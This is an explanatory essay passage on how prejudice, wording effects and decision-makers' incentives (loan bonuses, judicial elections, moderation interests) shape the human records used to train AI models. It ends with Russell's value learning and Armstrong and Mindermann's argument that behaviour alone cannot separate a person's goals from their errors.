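Agan and colleagues also compared two of Facebook's ranking systems. News Feed orders friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and in a survey of 300 users, people said they gave these choices more thought. In video interviews, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person among the first 60 items in their News Feed. Of these users, 436 also went through their first 60 suggested friends.

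When a user rated two posts equally, News Feed placed a post by a friend of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. The friend suggestions showed no detectable difference, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places. The researchers repeated the study with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed again favoured the user's own group, by 1.11 places. The estimate for friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but with so few users the true figure could be as high as 0.84.

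Users showed little sign of favouring their own group when they rated posts, so News Feed's bias does not seem to come from what people say they want. The result also held for posts by people outside their family. Users may have hidden their prejudices when rating posts, although they did not know that the study was about race.

It is harder to show that haste explains the difference between the two systems. They do different jobs, and Agan and colleagues had no access to the algorithms. Users also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but rated suggested friends by how familiar the person was. People know many others they don't want to befriend, so the comparison for suggested friends does not hold preference constant as the one for posts does.

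A smaller group of 104 users also showed the researchers the last ten posts they had liked or commented on.

| Posts | Share from the user's own group |
|---|---|
| The ten that users said they most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten that News Feed showed them | 50.5% |
| The last ten they had reacted to | 59.9% |

Facebook's ranking falls between what users said they wanted and what they did. One would expect this if Facebook learned from behaviour more biased than people's wishes. But people can react only to posts they see, and they see more of the posts ranked at the top, so the ranking itself may have caused some of the 59.9%.

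As a remedy, Agan and colleagues suggest that platforms compare quick behaviour with slow behaviour. If people linger over posts from their own group but comment on both groups' posts equally, the platform can treat the difference as an estimate of automatic bias and subtract it. A platform could also ask a small sample of users what they want to see, and use their answers to predict where everyone else's clicks are misleading.

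Both remedies assume that slower or more explicit choices are closer to what a person values. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain, and some prejudices will survive any amount of thought. The problem also arises outside social media. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of an algorithm that predicts the diagnoses a radiologist makes in the moment, although its designers hope to capture the radiologist's considered judgment.

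### Asking for facts or for a verdict

The wording of a question can also affect the answers, even when people have plenty of time. Suppose a website forbids obscene language. Its designers could ask people whether each comment contains obscene language and have a program apply the rule, or they could ask whether each comment breaks the rule. Logically, both methods should identify the same comments as violations.

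Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people judge the same item differently when asked whether it breaks a rule than when asked only which features it has. The researchers invented four codes of conduct: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. For instance, a dog was unsuitable if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. One group of participants saw only the list of features and said which ones were present. Another group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then chose their reasons from the same features. Each code had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people in each group judged every item. In total, 3,373 people took part.

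People who answered the factual question in effect reported more violations. The difference averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Errors adding up across features could explain part of this difference. If people wrongly tick each of three absent features 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of harmless items will count as violations. But this cannot explain all of it, because for 11 of the 12 individual features, people were less likely to say that the feature was present when they were judging a violation. It made little difference whether participants gave their verdict before or after their reasons. Telling the people who answered the factual question what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes suit an office, also did little to reduce the difference.

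Balagopalan and colleagues think that people give the benefit of the doubt when they are judging someone. A mistaken description is only a mistake, while a mistaken verdict may hurt somebody. If a person considers a false accusation k times as bad as a missed violation, the sensible policy is to find a violation only when its probability is above

k / (1 + k).

With k = 1, the threshold is 50%. With k = 3, it is 75%, so a skirt that seems 60% likely to count as short would be called short in a description but accepted under the dress code. The study did not measure k, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

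Models trained on the two sets of answers differed in the same direction as the answers did. When tested against people's verdicts, the models trained on factual answers were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had found none. The two models' predicted rates of violation differed by 13.48% for forum comments that mentioned men and by 14.55% for those that mentioned women. Training on factual answers reduced accuracy as much as mislabeling 20–40% of the training examples. For comments, switching to verdicts improved accuracy by 5.54%, compared with 2.12% for switching to a larger model.

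Designers who avoid biased human verdicts by collecting only facts and letting a program apply the rule would lose the leniency that people show in doubtful cases. The people affected might want the machine to learn that leniency. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting verdicts under conditions designed to limit bias, which costs more than reusing old labels. However, their participants made judgments about invented rules, and those judgments had no real consequences. A moderator with thousands of real comments to review may be less lenient.

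### Men's and women's ratings of abuse

Who answers a question may matter as well as how it is worded. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that crowdworkers had rated on a scale from very toxic to very healthy. About 56% of the raters were men and 29% were women; the rest were other or not stated. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mixture, then tested all of them on new comments.

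| Share of toxic comments that the classifiers detected | Toxic according to men | Toxic according to women |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Trained on women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

Classifiers trained on men's ratings performed almost the same as those trained on women's. Both were worse at detecting comments that women considered toxic than comments that men did, but about equally good at recognising the comments that each sex considered acceptable. The lower detection rate means that the classifiers missed a larger share of the comments that women found offensive, whereas Binns and colleagues interpret it as a tendency to flag speech that women did not find offensive.

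Women's ratings may simply have been harder to predict. Women agreed with one another somewhat less than men did, and fewer women rated each comment, so their average ratings contained more noise. A classifier trained on women's ratings could average out that noise during training, but the ratings used to test it would still be noisy. If so, the lower figures in the second column are weak evidence of whether the classifiers adopted men's standards.

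Women also rated comments as very slightly less toxic than men did, on average. Because the two groups mostly agreed, comparing them is a weak test of whether classifiers inherit their raters' standards. Binns and colleagues compared men and women partly because this gave them large samples of equal size, and they warn against drawing general conclusions about the sexes from the results. They suggest that platforms might care more about other divisions, such as that between liberals and conservatives.

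### Sixteen million moderated comments

Community editors at The New York Times used to review every comment as it came in. In 2017 the newspaper introduced Moderator, a tool it had developed with Jigsaw, a technology company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day*, the developers trained it on 16 million comments that staff had moderated by hand over ten years. CNN (2017) reported that the tool scores a comment for toxicity, obscenity and the likelihood that an editor would reject it.

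The last of these scores, likely rejection, trains Moderator to copy the editors' decisions. Toxicity is closer to the factual question in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, and they cite Perspective, the Jigsaw tool from which Moderator developed, as a case where factual labels are used to enforce a rule. If their finding applies to newspapers, a cut-off based on toxicity would tend to be harsher than the editors, while one based on likely rejection would be closer to the editors' practice, including any prejudice in it.

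Nieman Lab reported that the newspaper's moderation guidelines had changed over time. A model trained on ten years of decisions may therefore apply a mixture of old and current rules, unless its developers give more weight to recent cases. Nieman Lab's reporter also took the newspaper's moderation test and got only one answer "correct". This was one person's attempt, but it suggests that the editors had learned standards specific to the newspaper that an outsider would not guess, and that crowdworkers' ratings would be a poor substitute for the editors' decisions.

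The comments in the record also came from a limited range of articles. Digiday reported that only 10% of stories were open to comments at the time, and that the newspaper hoped to raise this to 80% by the end of the year. Google later said, on its page about the *New York Times* project, that the number of articles open to comments had tripled. If the newly opened articles attracted different kinds of comment, the model had to apply the editors' standards to cases they had seldom judged.

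The editors remained involved. One of them, Bassey Etim, told Poynter (2017) that they were "prioritizing comments based on the analytic likelihood that they will be approved". This saves time, but an editor who knows the prediction may read the comment differently, just as a reviewer who sees GRADE's score may read a doctoral application differently. Editors also corrected the tool's mistakes during testing, so some of its later training came from people reacting to its output.

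Moderators' political views could enter such a record in the same way as the judges' reactions to faces. Binns and colleagues cite a study in which news organisations acknowledged that moderators bring their own biases to the job. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of online conflicts between parties of unequal power, also cites earlier findings that human moderators are not always neutral. These general observations do not measure political bias among the volunteers who moderate many online communities. Removal rates alone would not measure it either. If volunteers removed 6% of conservatives' comments and 4% of liberals', the difference could be due to bias or to conservatives in that forum breaking the rules more often.

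A better test would be to show the same comments to moderators with different politics and compare their verdicts. Researchers could also ask outsiders to rate both the removed comments and the ones that stayed up, then check whether moderators treated equally abusive comments alike. They would have to ask whether each comment broke the forum's rules, because asking how toxic it was could make even a fair moderator look lenient. Political bias would be easier to find than the judges' reaction to grooming, since people already suspect it and know what to compare.

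## How decision-makers' own interests enter the record

A loan officer who isn't prejudiced can still be stricter with one group out of self-interest, for example when that group's applications are more trouble to handle. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a lender or the public, leaves decisions to an agent who has their own interests.

### A sum of two aims

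Write V(d, x) for how well decision d serves the purpose of the office in case x, and G(d, x) for what the official personally gains from it. The official chooses the d that maximises

V(d, x) + w × G(d, x),

where w is the weight the official gives to private gain. The record contains the decision but neither of the two terms. A copying model therefore learns to say yes wherever the sum favours yes, and inverse reinforcement learning, without further information, infers the sum as the official's goal.

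Take the loan officer who required a 0.80 chance of repayment from group A and 0.90 from group B. Suppose that every loan to group B involves an extra hour of paperwork, for which the lender doesn't pay. V is the lender's expected profit, and G is −1 for each unpaid hour. If the officer would sacrifice 0.125 of the lender's profit to avoid an hour of unpaid work, then w is 0.125, and the officer approves a B applicant only when

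0.25q − (1 − q) − 0.125 ≥ 0,

which means when q is at least 0.90. This officer may like group B perfectly well.

An officer who disliked group B could produce the same record. The two officers' decisions would differ only if the lender began paying for the extra hour or gave the paperwork to someone else. The first officer would then drop to 0.80, while the prejudiced one would stay at 0.90. A model trained on either officer's old decisions would also stay at 0.90, even if nobody had to do the paperwork any more.

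### Bonuses at a British lender

In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) traced a bias to the private interests of loan examiners at a British company that makes small loans at interest rates of about 600% a year. They studied 45,507 first-time applications that 254 examiners handled in the company's branches between 2012 and 2014. The examiners could only accept or reject applications, since the company fixed the amount and price of the loans. They earned a salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months.

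The company made most of its money later, from customers who kept topping up their loans over the next year or two. Repayment of the first loan accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. But the company could hardly base examiners' pay on profits that took two years to arrive, because 62% of examiners left within six months.

The bonus had nothing to do with nationality or age. It could still create a gap between groups if early repayment undervalued some customers more than others. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, an examiner approves an applicant when

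β × long-run profit ≥ t.

Here β is the share of a customer's long-run profit that shows up in the examiner's bonus, and t is the smallest benefit for which the examiner will say yes. Suppose t is £10, and β is 0.10 for one group and 0.05 for another, perhaps because people in the second group have irregular incomes and miss early payments more often. The examiner then in effect requires a long-run profit of £100 from each customer in the first group and £200 from each customer in the second.

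To find out whether this was happening, Dobbie and colleagues looked at marginal applicants, meaning those whom a lenient examiner would accept and a strict one would refuse. If examiners were maximising the company's profit, marginal applicants from every group would be equally profitable. A group whose marginal applicants bring in more must have faced a higher bar. The company assigned applicants to examiners by blind rotation, which made the comparison fair, as random assignment did in the New York bail study. (Immigrants usually saw an examiner from their own background, and the rotation operated among those examiners.)

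| Marginal applicants | Long-run profit per borrower |
|---|---|
| Native-born | £197 |
| Immigrant | £767 |
| Younger | £340 |
| Older | £688 |

The estimated gap of £570 between immigrant and native-born applicants is large but imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about £230 to £910. The difference between men and women was not significant.

These figures show a bias relative to profit, whatever its cause. To see whether the bonus explained it, the researchers repeated the test using default on the first loan, the kind of result that determined the bonus. Marginal immigrants were only 2.5 percentage points less likely to default than marginal native-born borrowers, and the difference was not significant. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that examiners treated the groups alike by the standard that determined their pay, but the margin of error of about 22 points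 in either direction weakens that conclusion. Marginal older borrowers were 14 points less likely to default than marginal younger ones. Prejudice against older applicants would produce a difference in that direction, but this one could also be due to chance.

The effect of strictness is more convincing. Compared with the most lenient fifth of examiners, the next fifth refused 8.5 percentage points more applicants. This lowered the default rate by 2.3 points, about half of what an algorithm could have achieved with the same number of refusals. It also lowered profit by £29 per applicant, whereas an algorithm that ranked people by predicted profit would have raised it by £38. The company would have made more profit by refusing the extra applicants at random. The examiners were evidently looking for signs of early default.

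Immigrants and older applicants were also the groups for whom early default was most misleading. At the same predicted risk of default, predicted profit was £38 higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants, and £24 higher for older applicants than for younger ones. There was no such difference between men and women, and no bias between them either. Prejudice is a less natural explanation, because immigrants mostly dealt with examiners from their own background and the examiners tended to be older.

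Dobbie and colleagues then simulated an outcome model trained on long-run profit. It increased profit by £55 per applicant, or 21%, and showed no sign of bias by nationality, age or sex. The company never used it, and the estimate assumes that the model's forecasts are right for people who never took out a loan.

The improvement depended on the choice of outcome. A lender in a hurry would more naturally train a model on first-loan default, because that result is available within months. Even without learning from the examiners' decisions, such a model would probably have ranked applicants much as they did and undervalued the same groups, because the label would have reflected the same incentive.

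The company's profit is also not the same as the borrowers' good. Some of the immigrants whom examiners turned away may have been better off without a loan at 600% interest, and Dobbie and colleagues say they cannot estimate the effect on welfare.

### Sentences before an election

Judges in most American states periodically face the voters. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) argue that this gives judges who want to stay in office a reason to become harsher as the vote approaches, whatever their own views. Voters know very little about trial judges, so a single publicised case can decide an election. The publicised cases nearly always involve apparent leniency, such as a robber who leaves prison early and robs again, while few voters hear about a sentence that was too long.

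Huber and Gordon tested this on 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Sitting judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. A judge about to face the voters gave longer sentences than one who had just been elected, after controlling for the crime, the defendant's characteristics and the sentencing guidelines. The difference was 24–37% of the median sentence of about a year. Even the most punitive judges became harsher. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment in the sample to the approach of elections, and the higher figure is 5.9% of the total prison time.

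*Crime, punishment, and politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2013) found that sentences for serious crimes in Washington State were around 10% longer at the end of a judge's political cycle than at the beginning. The average sentence in these cases was 67 months, so the difference was about half a year. Sentences above the recommended range became 50% more frequent and accounted for much of the increase. The study found no such cycle among judges who were about to retire, or for lesser crimes, which the public follows less closely.

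An approaching election might also make judges harsher by putting them under stress. *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* (Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues, 2019) could separate stress from a wish to please voters because North Carolina moves its judges to a different district every six months. Judges who fear for their jobs will be anxious wherever they sit, but only the voters of their home district can remove them. Before contested elections, sentences rose by about 10% in the judge's home district and did not change significantly elsewhere. They didn't rise when the judge had no opponent. This is strong evidence that the judges were trying to please voters.

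The main later challenge is to how widespread the pattern is. Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, collected sentencing data from ten states and found significant cycles only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, the three that earlier researchers had studied. In a previous version, *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?* (2019), they judged the estimates for Georgia, Minnesota and Kentucky precise enough to conclude there was no cycle. The data for Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee were inconclusive.

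Dippel and Poyker think the difference depends on whether sitting judges usually face a challenger. That explanation fits North Carolina well but Kentucky less well, where 33% of judicial elections had a challenger, about the same as in Washington, although Kentucky's campaigns had far fewer donors. It also fits Pennsylvania poorly, since sitting judges there face no opponent. The effect seems to be real where researchers have found it, but its size in one state is a poor guide to its size in another.

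Some people would deny that this is a private interest, since judges are elected to make them answer to the public. Huber and Gordon cite an experiment in which almost all the people who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one, but far fewer of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. If that holds generally, judges before an election are responding to voters who know little about the cases, and better-informed voters might not want the extra months.

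Electoral pressure always pushes judges toward longer sentences, so a model trained to copy their decisions would not average it out as it would the effects of their moods. Huber and Gordon estimate that this pressure accounted for 4–6% of the prison time in their Pennsylvania cases. A model trained on those sentences without the election dates would spread the extra time over all defendants, including those who would have appeared before a newly elected judge. If the data included the dates, the model might learn the election cycle and recommend longer sentences before elections.

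Prosecutors' interests can also enter the case file. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) estimates that an election year changes prison admissions by as much as replacing a typical district attorney with one at the 80th percentile of severity in the same state. The effect was larger when the election was contested, and it declined between 1986 and 2006 as public opinion on punishment softened. Prosecutors choose the charges, and a sentencing model treats the charge as a fact about the case. If a prosecutor brings a heavier charge because of an election, the model's input reflects that private interest before the judge decides anything.

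### Commercial interests in moderation

Social media companies make money from some of the people whose posts they moderate. Under Meta's cross-check programme, posts by selected users, including celebrities and business partners, received extra human review before removal and often stayed up in the meantime. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, concluded in December 2022 that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to serve Meta's stated human rights aims.

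Here V is enforcement of the site's rules and G is the goodwill of valuable users. A model trained on the resulting decisions could learn that a given insult is acceptable from an account with millions of followers, since follower count would be a proxy for commercial value. It is not publicly known whether Meta trained any model on these decisions.

There is little direct evidence that a working model has inherited an incentive. The election studies are about human judges, and Dobbie and colleagues only simulated their models. We can infer that inheritance is likely because two findings are well supported: incentives change decisions, and models trained to copy decisions reproduce consistent patterns in them. The training method treats a pattern the same way whether or not money or ambition caused it. But we can't infer from this how large the effect would be in any real system.

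Outsiders would find it hard to measure how decision-makers' own interests affect the record, because they would need to know the decision-makers' incentives as well as their decisions. A British lender gave Dobbie and colleagues detailed loan data but did not let them publish the exact terms of the bonus it paid its decision-makers.

### Choices made to teach a machine

The loan examiners and judges had no reason to think about what a machine might learn from them. People who know that their choices will train a machine have a new interest in using those choices to influence its later behaviour.

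In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing, so turning down an unfair offer costs money. Participants received offers from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI to play the game. The five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants each, and the payouts were only $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university.

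Participants who believed they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. Treiman, Ho and Kool had found in an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, that people did this even if they would never encounter the AI, so they were not simply trying to get better offers later.

The change also lasted. When participants played again after being told their answers would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still insisted on fairness more than the others did. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. The first session may instead have made people think about fairness and change their minds. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* mentions that Treiman had begun further experiments on the trainers' motives.

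Training adds a third term to the earlier formula, for the value a person places on what the machine learns. Suppose someone would normally give up at most $1 to reject an unfair split, and so would accept an unfair offer of $1.50. If teaching the machine to be fair is worth another $1 to her, she refuses. A model that ignores the third term will infer that she would give up at least $1.50 to avoid unfairness in ordinary life, and will overestimate how much she cares about it.

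The record is wrong if designers want to predict how people play the game. But it may be better than a record of ordinary play if they want a machine that makes fair offers, because participants were in effect saying how such a machine should behave.

The participants in these experiments mostly had a generous aim and little to gain. Someone with a larger stake could use the same method for a worse purpose. A loan officer might reject more applicants from group B so that the model learns to do the same. A recruiter who fears for her job might choose erratically so that the model performs badly. Moderators with strong political views could remove borderline comments from the other side.

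The temptation to distort decisions grows with the number of decisions the model will make. Suppose a record contains 10,000 borderline loan applications, and a lender then uses a model that approves borderline applicants at the same rate. If an officer refuses 100 people he would otherwise have approved, the approval rate falls by one percentage point, and the model refuses 10,000 more of the next million borderline applicants. Each distorted decision changes 100 later ones, but the officer faces consequences only for his own, such as a smaller bonus or an awkward conversation with a manager.

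Designers could try to estimate the distortion by comparing the choices people make while training a machine with those they make when no machine is learning. But Treiman and colleagues found that the distortion persists after training, so people who have already trained a machine may no longer provide a clean baseline. Designers would need records from before anyone knew about the training, or from people who were never told of it.

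## Why choices alone do not show what a person values

Stuart Russell probably has the best reply to cases like St George's and the loan examiners. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), he proposed machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. He answered the worry that people often behave badly by saying that a machine can understand bad behaviour without copying it.

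### An official who takes bribes

Russell gives the example of a passport official who takes bribes because he needs to feed his family and send his children to school. A model trained to copy his decisions would learn to favour applicants who pay. Russell's proposed machine would instead learn that the man wants an education for his children, and would help him get it without stealing from anyone. It has no aims of its own that a bribe could serve, and it has to respect everyone's preferences, including the applicants'. It might even help people resist motives they would rather not have.

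Russell developed the idea in his book *Human Compatible*. 80,000 Hours' interview with him, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, summarises its three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In one version of inverse reinforcement learning, the machine begins with a probability for each thing a person might want and revises the probabilities as it watches them act.

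Russell thinks that nobody can infer a person's preferences from behaviour alone. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to a computer, he chose the moves that lost him the game, but he wanted to win. To infer that from his moves, a machine needs a model that includes the limits of human thinking. Russell said this model would be very complicated, but that researchers can work on it.

The bribery example is easier than a real case because Russell tells us the motive. A machine with only a record of the bribes would have to infer the motive. The official might need the money for school fees or gambling debts, enjoy making people pay, or think the payments are a customary fee that harms nobody.

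### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether behaviour alone could ever settle such questions. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R states the person's goals in numbers. The planner p is everything that turns those goals into actions, including errors and biases. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

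p(R) = π.

Explaining someone's behaviour means finding a planner and a reward function that together produce that person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can for the machine by giving it the exact policy. For the loan officer with two thresholds, it would have the officer's answer to every possible application at every interest rate. It could already predict everything the officer does, so further observation would add no information.

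Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. No decision in the record could therefore disprove the claim that the officer's only goal is to lend as much as possible to group B, because someone making that claim can always add that the officer is hopeless at pursuing the goal.

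The ambiguity between goals and errors is more serious than the previously known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, and it can remain however many environments one watches a person in. Some of the earlier ambiguities are harmless. For example, behaviour cannot reveal the scale of a person's rewards, but doubling every reward does not change which action is best. Others disappear if one can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments.

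It can also lead to very bad results. Regret is the difference between the best result a person could have had, judged by their true goals, and the result they get. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to conclude that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

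### Three explanations nobody would offer

Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations over contrived ones, does not solve this problem, although it does get around similar theorems in many other kinds of machine learning. It might seem to rule out absurd explanations, such as a planner that ignores its goals, but Armstrong and Mindermann construct three very simple explanations that fit any behaviour at all.

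| Explanation | Applied to the loan officer | What a machine serving these goals would do |
|---|---|---|
| The person has no goals, and the planner just produces the behaviour | The officer does not care who gets a loan | Anything, since no result is better than another |
| The person's goal is to do exactly what they do, and they plan perfectly | The officer gets one point for every decision the officer would in fact make | Copy the officer, including the 0.90 threshold for group B |
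| The person's goal is to avoid doing what they do, and they always choose the worst option | The officer loses one point for every decision the officer would in fact make | Reverse every decision |

The middle row reduces value learning to copying, because a machine that used it would treat the officer's prejudices and every accidental error as values.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the officer's decisions has 1,000 lines. Running the planner on the goals in any correct explanation also reproduces those decisions, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than 1,000 lines. The three absurd explanations consist of the same 1,000 lines plus a few more, such as an instruction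 to give a point whenever the officer's action matches the program's output. They are therefore about as short as a correct explanation can be.

An explanation that people would find reasonable has to contain more, because it must specify which decisions were mistakes and how bad each one was. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a person's judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation of someone's behaviour would include how strongly this bias affects that person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details take another 200 lines, the reasonable explanation is about 200 lines longer than the absurd ones, and so ranks below them when shorter explanations are preferred.

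This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. The main evidence for it is that people who agree about what someone did can disagree about whether it was rational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. This would be hard to explain if behaviour alone determined what counts as a mistake. The disagreements suggest that judgments about someone's rationality contain information that is not in their behaviour, but they don't show how much.

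Changing the definition of simplicity does not seem to help. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol, but the inventor would already have to know the right explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either. Requiring the goals and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd explanations but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the person has no goals in half of all situations and, in the other half, wants to do exactly what they do.

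Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person from their exact opposite. Write −R for the reversed goals, and −p for a planner that treats any goals it receives as if they were reversed. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

because the two reversals cancel out. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program. So an officer who wants the lender to make money and is fairly good at it is about as simple as an officer who wants the lender to lose money and is very bad at it. A machine that chose the wrong one of these would look for the borrowers most likely to default.

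Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show that the same choice can fit opposite goals. Alice has such a strong hand that Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he is very unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and take his confident betting as a sign that he has them. One could try to find out by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people already make many assumptions when they interpret each other's behaviour.

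### Four readings of the loan officer

Even if the designers rule out every absurd explanation, such as the loan officer trying to bankrupt the lender, the four ordinary reasons for the 0.90 threshold remain. How group B should be treated depends on which of those reasons is correct.

| Why the officer requires 0.90 from group B | Where the explanation puts it | Most profitable threshold for the lender |
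|---|---|---|
| The officer dislikes group B and would give up 0.125 of profit to avoid each loan | Goals | 0.80 |
| The officer believes that B's chance of repaying is 10 points lower than it is | Planner | 0.80 |
| Each loan to B brings unpaid paperwork, which the officer would give up 0.125 of profit to avoid | Goals, as a private interest | 0.80 |
| Each loan to B really costs the lender an extra 0.125 | Goals, as part of the job | 0.90 |

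A machine of the kind Russell describes would give each reading a probability. Let P be the probability that the extra cost is real. The expected profit on a loan to an applicant from B with a chance q of repaying is then

0.25q − (1 − q) − 0.125P,

and the machine should approve if q is at least 0.80 + 0.10P. But all four readings predict exactly the same decisions, so the record gives no reason to revise P. It stays where the designers set it, whether the record contains a hundred decisions or a million. If they started with P at 0.25, the threshold for B is 0.825, and an applicant with a 0.85 chance of repaying gets a loan. If they started at 0.75, the threshold is 0.875 and the same applicant does not.

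Observing the officer under new conditions helps less than one might expect. When the gain on a repaid loan rose to 0.50 in the earlier example, a fixed dislike of group B implied a threshold of 0.75. An officer with the false belief would lower the threshold only to about 0.77. A threshold of 0.77 would seem to prove that the officer has a false belief. But it would also fit an officer whose dislike has grown from 0.125 to 0.15 per loan. It would be odd for a dislike of people to depend on the interest rate, and an analyst could reasonably dismiss the idea. The reason for dismissing it comes from what the analyst knows about people, however, and not from the officer's decisions. (Other kinds of data can narrow the readings further. The lender's accounts, for instance, should show whether the extra cost is real.)

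Russell could reply that his machine is supposed to be uncertain. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his view that AI systems will stay safe because they are unsure of our preferences and need our guidance. A machine that cannot tell which of the four readings is right should then ask someone before it refuses applicants from group B. Asking is much better than choosing a reading with false confidence, but an answer is also behaviour, and an officer who dislikes group B has a motive to say that the extra cost is real.

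Russell also said after his talk that a machine's deference to people should depend on how rational they are. A self-driving car taking a five-year-old to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off on the way. But a person's rationality is part of the planner, so the machine cannot learn how rational someone is from behaviour alone either.

### What economists assume

Economists who infer preferences from choices have the same difficulty, which they call the identification problem. Rawat and Rust explain it by counting unknowns. If there are ten possible situations and two possible actions, ten probabilities fully describe a person's behaviour, one for choosing a given action in each situation. By Rawat and Rust's formula, the person's rewards, beliefs and patience add up to 211 unknown numbers, and many combinations of these produce the same ten probabilities.

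Any pattern of choices can be fitted perfectly by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If an officer approves a certain kind of application 90% of the time, approving gets a reward of log 0.9, or −0.11, and refusing gets log 0.1, or −2.30. Under the usual formula for noisy choices, with the noise parameter set at 1, these rewards predict approval exactly 90% of the time. But they only restate how often the officer approves, so they can't be used to learn why.

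To separate beliefs from values, economists add assumptions. A common one is rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An analyst who assumed this about the loan officer would rule out the false belief and attribute the 0.90 to dislike or to some cost. Other researchers assume the goals and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server only wants to win the game, and so attributed poor choices of where to serve to distorted beliefs about what works. An analyst who assumed that the loan officer only wants profit would conclude from the same lending data that the officer has a false belief about group B.

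The economists Bohren, Haggag, Imas and Pope have pointed out that researchers studying discrimination can mistake the effects of an inaccurate belief about a group for dislike. This can happen when they consider only dislike and accurate beliefs as explanations.

Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists' predictions about new conditions depend on "hard-to-verify assumptions", but they cite field experiments in which models built from a control group's behaviour accurately predicted how another group would respond to a change. This is good evidence that the assumptions can be accurate enough for forecasting, but weaker evidence that the models have found what people value, because a person and their exact opposite in Armstrong and Mindermann's theory would respond to the change in the same way.

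### Learning people's errors from data

A machine needs some model of human error to infer values from choices, and a wrong model can lead it to infer the wrong values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work. A machine that assumed people give too much weight to immediate pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

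Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could avoid such mistakes by learning from data how an agent plans. They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of the first six. A program inferred the rewards from an agent's behaviour, and the researchers then calculated how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

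| What the program assumed about the agent's planning | Average over all 12 agents | Perfect agent | Noisy agent without a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is perfect | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| It is perfect apart from noise | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Learned from other tasks where the rewards were known | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |

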